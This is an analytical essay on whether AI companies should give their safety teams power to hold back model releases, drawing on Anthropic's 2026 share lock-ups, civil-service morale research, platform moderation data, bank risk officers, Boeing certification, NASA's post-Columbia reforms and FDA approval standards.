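### A financial stake in the launch

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Many employees will become millionaires as they sell, but KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes restrictions that lift in stages, last well into 2027 and also apply to former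 employees.

A tester who discovers a dangerous capability in one of Anthropic's models will find it hard to sell her shares before the news gets out. The restrictions on selling prevent insider trading, but they also leave much of her wealth dependent on how the launch goes.

Suppose she owns $5 million of the company's shares, and the share price would fall by 2% if the company held back a major model and by 40% if a released model did serious harm. Holding the model back would cost her $100,000, while releasing it would cost her $2 million if it did serious harm. If she cared only about money, she would favour release whenever the probability of that harm was below 5%, which makes her far less cautious than the company in the running example. The 2% and 40% are guesses, but the share price leaves out most of the harm to outsiders whatever the true figures are.

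Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove this incentive. Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one, and Canelakes points out that the value of the resulting gifts depends on the share price. If an employee pledges shares worth $1 million and the company adds three times as many, a 2% fall in the price costs her chosen charities $80,000. An effective altruist on the safety team could therefore have a charitable reason to release a model as well as a reason to hold it back.

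Employees at Anthropic also get votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets up a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no right to profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allotting these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. The votes give staff who care about more than money some formal power, but not over releases, and the safety team is only part of the workforce.

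### Whose judgement can anyone check?

A safety team's work is much harder to score than a procurement officer's, which anyone with the records can check by comparing a contract's final cost with its initial price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict.

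Even a long record of releases would do little to show whether leadership or the safety team estimates risk more accurately. Suppose leadership thinks a typical model carries a 0.5% risk of serious harm and the team thinks it is 1.2%. The chance of releasing 20 such models without serious harm is about 90% if leadership is right and 79% if the team is. After 20 safe releases, someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely should think there is only about a 54% chance that leadership is right. If the company had held the models instead, it would have learned nothing from experience about the risk.

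The company can check a safety team's narrower predictions, though, such as how often a new safeguard will fail under attack or what an outside tester will find. It will know within weeks how accurate they were. Someone who uses her position to push an agenda would find it harder to hide a pattern of exaggeration in forecasts like these.

### The same officers under different presidents

Spenkuch and colleagues used procurement contracts, which have measurable results, to test whether officials do worse work when they disagree with the people in charge. They matched about two million federal employees, two-thirds of those in their data, to voter records. They linked 15,187 procurement officers to 1.08 million non-defence contracts for services and works signed between 2004 and 2019.

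Democratic and Republican officers may differ in many ways, so the researchers compared each officer with herself under different presidents. When Obama replaced Bush, Democratic officers gained a president of their own party and Republican officers lost one. The reverse happened when Trump replaced Obama. The researchers also adjusted for the month of the contract and, in stricter versions, for its size, its type and the department.

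Contracts overran their initial cost by 18.6% on average. The same officers' overruns were about 1.1 percentage points higher under a president of the other party, roughly 6% of the average overrun. (The working paper estimated about 8%.) The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Contracts expected to last at least 148 days also had longer delays under a president of the other party. The cost results were similar for both changes of president, and overruns in the two groups of officers had not been diverging beforehand.

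Spenkuch and colleagues then looked for the cause, and morale was the explanation that remained. Officers who disagreed with the president did not get more contracts or harder ones, and their promotions depended no less on performance. In a government survey with more than 5.5 million responses from 2006 to 2020, groups of staff with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their department's mission when a Democrat was president.

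The evidence for a morale effect is weaker, and Spenkuch and colleagues call it suggestive. The survey has no question about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department. Effort was self-reported. Staff more likely to support the president also reported more constructive feedback from their supervisors, so some of the change may have come from how supervisors treated them.

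The study is about party membership and does not show that officers misused their positions. An overrun on a cleaning contract helps neither party, and it looks much more like a result of low motivation than of sabotage.

### A safety team that keeps losing

Leaders who often overrule their safety team might worry that its work will suffer too. If the finding about procurement officers carried over directly, the damage would be small. In the earlier testing example, where leadership decides and the team has a 0.5% threshold, cutting the team's testing by 6% lowers the company's gain per model from 0.226 to about 0.224. Letting the team decide, with freedom to hold untested models, lowered the gain to 0.037, so morale alone is a poor reason to give a safety team the final decision.

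But the procurement officers went on choosing suppliers and supervising contracts whoever was president, so the 6% measures the effect of staff disliking the organisation's direction while keeping their authority. A safety team that leadership always overrules also loses its reason to look for problems. The team with the 0.1% threshold, for example, did no testing when it could only advise. The effect of losing that reason could be far larger than the effect measured in the civil service.

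Disagreement could also make a safety team work harder. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser works harder when the decision-maker disagrees with him, because evidence might change her mind. A procurement officer can't change the president's mind with a well-run contract, so the study couldn't have detected this effect. A safety team that loses most arguments but wins some when it brings strong evidence may work very hard. Leaders can encourage this by telling the team what evidence would have changed their decision.

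Spenkuch and colleagues leave open whether such disagreements do more harm in government or in private firms, where staff can leave and managers can move them. At an AI company, the first sign of trouble might be a resignation rather than a careless test. Leadership's aims can also change while the staff stay the same. For people who joined because of a promise to pause, the company dropping that promise is like a change of president for civil servants, even if the chief executive stays.

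### What a long list of holds can show

If a safety team recommends holding back nearly every model it reviews, critics may take this as proof of bias, much as American conservatives pointed to the number of their accounts that social media platforms had suspended. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined that complaint using data on 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election.

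Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend users who supported Trump as users who supported Biden, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But the Trump supporters also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites. Academics or fact-checkers might have rated the sites unfairly, but the difference remained when the researchers used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or from groups of only Republicans. They found similar patterns in data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

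An invented example shows how a neutral rule could produce such a gap. Suppose a platform ignores users' politics and suspends 20% of those who often share unreliable news and 2% of everyone else. If 80% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's often share unreliable news, the platform will suspend 16.4% of the first party's supporters and 3.8% of the second's, a ratio of 4.3 to 1.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), Mosleh and colleagues argue that unequal suspensions don't establish that a policy is biased. They did not prove that Twitter's moderators were neutral, since a platform could have a good reason to suspend one group more often and still treat it unfairly in close cases. A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used a system on X (formerly Twitter) that judges a post misleading only when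 users with diverse views agree. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, which makes it harder to blame the earlier result on biased fact-checkers.

The number of holds is just as ambiguous. If models' risks are spread evenly between 0% and 1.6%, a team with a threshold of 0.16% will hold 90% of them. A team that uses leadership's own threshold of 1% will also hold 90% if the risks are spread evenly between 0% and 10%.

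The share of models a team holds also depends on which models reach it. Suppose other staff approve the safest 60% of models and send the team only the rest, whose risks run from 0.96% to 1.6%. A team with leadership's threshold would hold 93.75% of the models it saw. The team with the 0.1% threshold would hold the same share if it reviewed every model. Leaders should therefore find out what happened to the models a team never saw before they call it biased.

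A better test would copy the Republican-only panels. The company could give the evidence on each model the team held back to reviewers who generally favour release, without telling them what the team recommended, and ask them to estimate the risk. If risks run up to 1.6% and everyone reads the evidence the same way, these reviewers should estimate the risk at below 1% for none of the models held back by a team with a 1% threshold, 45% of those held back by a team with a 0.5% threshold, and 60% of those held back by a team with a 0.1% threshold.

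If the reviewers put the risk of many held models below 1%, the safety team may have used a lower threshold or estimated the risk to be higher. Leaders need the team's own written estimates to tell which. The comparison with moderation is also imperfect, because anyone can visit a news site and judge it, but the danger of an unreleased AI model is a forecast that both the reviewers and the team may get wrong.

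### The charge of an ideological agenda

Critics of AI safety think its beliefs came before the evidence. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls warnings about human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, thinks that some caution is warranted but that the warnings are turning into a panic. Trump calls the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". CBS News, which reports all three remarks, adds that opponents of a slowdown fear restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

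These remarks concern public warnings more than any company's safety team. The charge arose in a case closer to release decisions in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Vinod Khosla, an investor in the company, called effective altruism the directors' religion and wrote that its misapplication could have delayed AI's benefits to the world.

Applied to safety teams, the argument is roughly that staff arrive already believing that advanced AI may kill everyone, and they hire people who agree. On this view, they recommend holding the release when a test finds a problem and ask for a better test when it finds nothing. Users then lose useful tools and more reckless competitors get ahead, because of decisions made by people nobody elected.

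The comparison with politically motivated staff is partly fair. A group that recruits from one circle of friends will probably share the same blind spots, and a second reviewer from that circle adds little. But a strong belief about AI doesn't make someone a damaging ideologue, just as believing that bridges can fall down doesn't make a structural engineer one. The important question is whether evidence can change that person's recommendation. Before testing starts, leaders can ask the team which results would lead it to support a release. The critics have a point if the team can't name any, and a stronger one if it gets the results it named and then keeps asking for more.

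Critics also disagree about the motive. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to shape regulation in its own favour, which would be a commercial strategy. A company that used fear to handicap its rivals would keep releasing its own models, whereas true believers would hold back their own company's models.

Defenders of safety teams reply that commercial staff have preferences too. After Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within days. Many of the employees no doubt believed that the board had behaved badly, but they also stood to gain from a pending sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Few people described them as an ideological faction, although they used the threat of leaving to reverse a decision that the board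 had the formal authority to make.

In the running example, a product manager who values a safe launch at 3 has a threshold of 2.9% and never supports a hold. His record is even more one-sided than the strictest safety team's, but it attracts less comment because people expect a company to launch.

This reply shows that a preference about the outcome doesn't disqualify anyone from giving advice, but not that safety staff have the right threshold. Opposite biases also won't reliably cancel out. Leaders who hear from both groups can learn the most from advice that goes against the adviser's usual leaning, so they should pay close attention when a product manager asks for a delay or when the most worried person on the safety team is content to release.

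### When staff pressure makes models safer

Employees who lose an argument about a release can pressure leadership, for instance by threatening to quit. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes pressure that improves safety from pressure that mostly wins concessions meant to quiet complaints. He thinks threats work best when well-informed staff negotiate directly with the company. Leaders agree to changes up to some total cost, and the staff choose the ones that reduce risk the most for that cost. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company does what it agreed to.

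When the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought much about the subject, leaders have a different problem to solve. They want to calm people down as cheaply as possible, and the measures that do this may have little effect on risk. Suppose leaders are willing to bear a cost of 6 and can choose among four measures, with made-up numbers:

| Measure | Cost | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Approval from staff |
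|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what the model does in use | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| More tests for biological risks | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| A one-week pause before launch | 5 | 0.02 | 8 |
| A public pledge on responsible AI | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |

Given the choice, safety staff would take the monitoring and the tests, which together cut the risk by half a percentage point. Leaders who wanted to appease the workforce would choose the pause and the pledge, which would win more than three times as much approval for the same cost but cut the risk by only 0.03 points. If staff then persuaded leaders to spend more on appeasement, the models might not become any safer.

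Concerned employees can try to direct their colleagues' anger at the choices that matter most, but Shlegeris expects this to be clumsy. He sees similar distortions when the pressure comes from regulators or outside assessors, who must ask for things they can verify and defend in public. He also argues that some measures are worth pursuing mainly because a company will agree to them. A slightly less effective safeguard that is easy to explain and check may do more good than a better one that leadership refuses.

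Staff who are hardest to replace gain the most influence by threatening to quit. They may be the engineers who train the models rather than the safety staff who test them, so safety staff have more influence when those engineers share their concerns. A threat is also more credible when the person can afford to quit. Anthropic's employees will be better able to afford it from spring 2027, when many can sell most of their shares, although some may then leave without making any demands.

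Leaders who want more safety from the same concessions can let the safety team choose which ones to make. They would limit the total they are willing to concede, and the team would choose the tests and safeguards within that limit. Leaders could likewise let the team hold up to a set number of releases.

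## Evidence from banks, aircraft, spaceflight and medicines

Banks, aircraft makers, space agencies and drug regulators gave cautious specialists a say over risky decisions long before AI companies did. The results varied widely. At one European bank, requiring a risk manager's approval for risky mortgages cut defaults by more than half. At Boeing, employees with the formal power to withhold approval signed off on the system implicated in two fatal crashes.

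### Risk officers at US banks

Bank executives and traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose very large sums. A chief risk officer is supposed to restrain them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks with stronger risk officers suffered smaller losses. They collected data on 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

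They scored each bank every year on six features. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive officer, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. The score reflects the officer's standing, but not whether the officer can block a trade or only advise against it.

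The study's main measure of risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. If a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the fall was 5% to 13% smaller the next year, depending on the method, or about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had falls about 11% smaller in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

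But a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a strong risk officer, who would get credit for caution that was already there. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that a bank's risk culture lasts. The banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen those functions more than other banks did.

The link remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that never changes. It also remained when they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own culture shouldn't affect. However, banks of similar size may have changed together in other ways during those years, for example because of a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on what banks could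 do. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that changes in a bank's appetite for risk may explain part of the link, but doubt that they explain all of it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test because it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law had forced to act with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no sign that the new committees or officers had caused the fall. One comparison gave weak evidence that the officers increased risk.

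Balasubramanyan and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, whose findings conflict. One found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board earned better returns in 2007 and 2008. Another found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives, perhaps because managers felt the appointment gave them licence to take risks.

The two main studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a bank gave its risk function, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured what happened when the law required a bank to create a post it had chosen not to have. Such a bank can comply without giving the officer any power. A law that only required AI companies to appoint a head of safety might have equally little effect.

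The board may matter as much as the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the two separately and found that the officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits during the crisis, while the quality of the board committee was linked to fewer bad loans and smaller falls on the worst days. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither feature alone had a clear effect on risk. Together, these results modestly support giving an AI company's safety team a knowledgeable board committee to report to.

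### A second signature on a mortgage

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied a case much closer to joint approval. A major European bank calculated the risk of each mortgage application from hard data, such as the borrower's finances. If the risk was above a cut-off, both the loan officer and a risk manager had to approve the loan. Applications just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their default rates probably comes from the second approval. The bank also moved the cut-off during the study period, which allowed a second comparison. Across 75,000 applications, Berg found that involving risk managers cut default rates by more than half.

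The bank deliberately rewarded loan officers for the volume of lending and risk managers for keeping risk low, as Berg (2014) explains in an earlier draft. Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely got a candidate rejected, but people behaved better because he was there.

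If that explanation is right, the number of vetoes is a poor measure of how much having a veto achieves. Even if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has never halted a release, the company's managers may prepare releases more carefully because it could halt one. Berg's result also suggests that a second reviewer can be useful without separate evidence if the reviewer has different incentives.

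Fewer defaults don't prove that the bank gained, because a bank that refused every loan would have none. Suppose a good loan earns 1 and a default costs 20. Cutting defaults from 4% to 2% raises the average value of a loan from 0.16 to 0.58, so the bank gains unless its lending falls by more than 72%. An AI company would need to know both what its safety team prevented and how many good releases the company lost.

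Mortgages are also much easier to review than AI models. The bank had a score that determined which applications needed a second approval, and it could learn within a few years which borrowers had defaulted. A single bad mortgage does little damage, so the bank could make some mistakes and learn from them.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,400 people belonged to the unit that made safety decisions on the FAA's behalf. They were supposed to be independent, but Boeing paid them and could influence their careers. Formally, they had more power than any AI company's safety team, because Boeing needed their approval.

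Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Aviación al Día (2021), investigators found that a redesign had made the flight-control system involved much riskier, and that Boeing employees had approved the final design. A congressional investigation also found that Boeing's management was unwilling to share technical details about the aircraft. People can make little use of a right to refuse approval if they don't know what has changed.

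In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, conducted before the crashes, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the survey in a chapter on production pressure. The FAA sent Boeing letters about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included such pressure.

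The pressure continued after the crashes. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 members of the Boeing unit, and 11 of them raised concerns. Even if the FAA had picked them at random, a sample this small would be consistent with a true share of about 20% to 52%. In a later survey that Boeing commissioned, 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that concerns appeared to be lessening. The three figures don't establish a trend, because the questions and respondents may have differed. None of them measures how many approvals the pressure changed.

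Some employees had conflicting duties as well as demanding managers. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to both prepare General Electric engines for tests and run those tests for the FAA. An AI researcher who both builds a model's safeguards and judges whether they are adequate would have the same conflict.

Moving the decision to the regulator would not have solved everything, because specialists can lose real authority there too. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

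After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that clear each new 737 MAX to fly, and only began returning some of that work in September 2025. A law Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual members of the company units that do certification work for it, and forbids managers to interfere with their work. The law also created an expert panel. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

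Boeing is the closest case to an AI safety officer with a veto, because the reviewers worked for the company whose product they judged. But it is a single company, studied after a disaster, and nobody knows how many unsafe designs its reviewers stopped before anyone outside heard of them.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them.

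After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system for lacking staff, money, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but it found that many of the old weaknesses had returned and that managers were overconfident.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as abnormal, and check for itself that each shuttle was ready for launch. Only this authority could grant exceptions to the standards. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, so that it had no stake in the shuttle programme's costs or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

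This delegation is limited. The programme's managers would still run the shuttle, but they could not relax a standard to meet a launch date. An AI company could likewise let its leadership choose when to release a model but have someone else decide on any exception to its testing rules. The board did not trust renewed vigilance to last, and the same worry leads companies to adopt rules that bind them under launch pressure.

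The board wanted a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards. NASA created an Independent Technical Authority. The group that checked NASA's progress judged that the agency had met the intent of these recommendations, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. NASA also set up a separate engineering and safety centre to carry out its own tests and reviews.

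In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Under the new arrangement, NASA's specialists could object openly and the administrator had to answer for overruling them, but he still made the final decision.

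The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in fatal accidents, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%. NASA also improved the tank and added inspections in orbit, so even if safety did improve, the new authority might have contributed little.

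After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were nearly right and the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. This is a good reason to record risk estimates from both AI safety teams and their leaders, though it doesn't prove that the safety teams' estimates are better.

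### An outside regulator for medicines

A US drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA can refuse a drug but cannot make a company sell one, so both must agree before a drug is sold.

The FDA is external to the companies it regulates, unlike an AI company's safety team. A drug company can't dismiss the FDA's reviewers, and they don't share in the profits if a drug sells well. The FDA's record is therefore evidence about what independent reviewers do with real power, and only indirectly about a company's own staff. The FDA also sees applications from the whole industry, which helps it judge how likely a new drug is to work, while an AI company's safety team sees mostly its own company's models.

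Independence can make reviewers too cautious. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market group, argues that the FDA suffers more from approving a bad drug than from rejecting a good one, because newspapers write about patients killed by a drug, while those who die waiting for one go unnoticed. AI safety staff may fear blame too, but they also have reasons to favour a release, including their shares in the company and their ties to colleagues.

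The FDA is under time pressure too. It has had deadlines for its reviews since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious warning.

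Haste may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers might take longest over the drugs that are hardest to assess, and those could be more dangerous whatever the deadline. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and those had taken even longer. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The study is a warning to AI companies about safety vetoes that expire on a fixed date, because the deadline may push the team to approve a model before finishing its tests. The team would have less reason to rush if an expired veto led only to a restricted release.

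### Testing a reviewer for excess caution

Whether a reviewer is too cautious depends on how much harm wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections each cause. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated both harms for 25 of the leading causes of death in the US, calculated how strict the approval standard should be for each disease, and compared the result with the FDA's actual standard.

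The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm from wrongly rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. To estimate the harm from approving a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. They assumed that a drug had an even chance of working. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer then does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, while rejecting a good drug for prostate cancer does somewhat less harm than approving a useless one.

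Let r be the ratio of these two expected costs, and let d be the gap between the average results of a working drug and a useless one, in standard errors. The trial result should then have to exceed

d/2 − ln(r)/d.

If both mistakes are equally harmful, r is 1 and the bar is halfway between the two average results. A higher r lowers the bar. A larger trial separates good drugs from useless ones more clearly but delays a good drug for everyone, so Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the bar and the trial size together. The table gives some of their results.

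| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best standard at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

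The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. If 60% work instead of 50%, the best figure rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The same formulas give about 7% if one drug in five works, and 2.6% if one in twenty does. A regulator that expected almost every candidate to fail could therefore defend the usual standard. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine new results with prior evidence of this kind. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on that guidance.

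The method also works in reverse: if we assume that a reviewer's standard is the best one, the formulas give the losses that would justify it. A conventional trial that passes 2.5% of useless drugs and 90% of good ones would be right for a disease with 17,500 patients and a severity of about 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases.

An AI company could apply the reverse test to its safety team. Suppose the team records its probability of serious harm for each model, then releases those at 0.4% or below and holds those at 0.6% or above. Its release threshold lies between these figures, so it treats serious harm as between 166 and 249 times as important as the benefit of a safe release. Leaders can then ask the team to defend that ratio, which is more useful than arguing about whether the team is "risk-averse".

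The right ratio still depends on whose gains and losses count. A team's threshold of 0.5% implies a ratio of 199, which is too cautious if the right ratio is the company's own 99, but too lax if it is the 333 from the earlier example that included outsiders. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that patients, doctors, companies and others should advise the FDA on how harmful each mistake would be, while FDA officials keep the final decision so that no group can exploit the system. An AI company could take similar advice from outsiders before judging its safety team.

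A reviewer who uses one standard for every model is probably too lax about some and too strict about others. The company's threshold of 1% falls to about 0.2% for a minor upgrade, as in the GPT-6.1 example, and rises to about 4.8% for a model worth five times as much as usual, perhaps because hospitals urgently need it. A team that held everything above 1% would wrongly release upgrades with risks between 0.2% and 1%, and wrongly hold hospital models with risks between 1% and 4.8%. Leaders can check for this without knowing any model's true risk, as long as they have the team's written estimates.

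### How far the evidence carries over to AI

A title or a formal right to refuse achieved little by itself. Banks that appointed risk officers only because the law required it became no safer as a result, and Boeing's reviewers approved a dangerous design. The second approval at Berg's bank worked much better. A fixed rule determined which loans needed it, and the risk managers gained nothing from more lending. To get the same benefit, an AI company would have to stop product managers from choosing which models the safety team reviews, and ensure that the team's pay and promotion don't depend on launches.

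The evidence on aircraft, the shuttle and medicines also suggests that schedules distort judgement. This happened at a private company and at two government agencies, so moving a decision outside the company may not be enough. None of these cases shows that specialists should have the final decision on everything. The best-measured success was an arrangement that required two people with opposing incentives to agree.

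AI releases differ from all of these cases in how little anyone can learn from past decisions.

| Setting | Past decisions to learn from | How a bad approval comes to light | Who employs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 75,000 applications at one bank | The borrower defaults | The bank |
| Aircraft | Decades of flights | Faults, near misses and crashes | The manufacturer |
| Space shuttle | 135 flights | Damage, or loss of the shuttle | NASA |
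| Medicines | Many trials and approvals | Side effects, warnings and withdrawals | The government |
| Major AI models | A small number of releases | Misuse or accidents that may be hard to trace | The AI company |

In the earlier example, 20 safe releases did little to show whether leadership's estimate of 0.5% or the safety team's 1.2% was right. It would take about 330 safe releases to make the odds ten to one in leadership's favour. Models also change so quickly that the early releases would provide little evidence about the later ones. A 2011 mortgage is much more like a 2008 mortgage than a new AI model is like one from three years earlier.

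AI companies could still run something like Berg's study on smaller decisions. A company that gives selected customers access to a model's most dangerous capabilities may receive thousands of applications. It could score each applicant's risk, require the safety team's approval above a cut-off, and compare how often customers just above and just below it misused the model. The results would show whether requiring approval prevents harm and how many legitimate customers it turns away, but they wouldn't settle who should decide on a major release.
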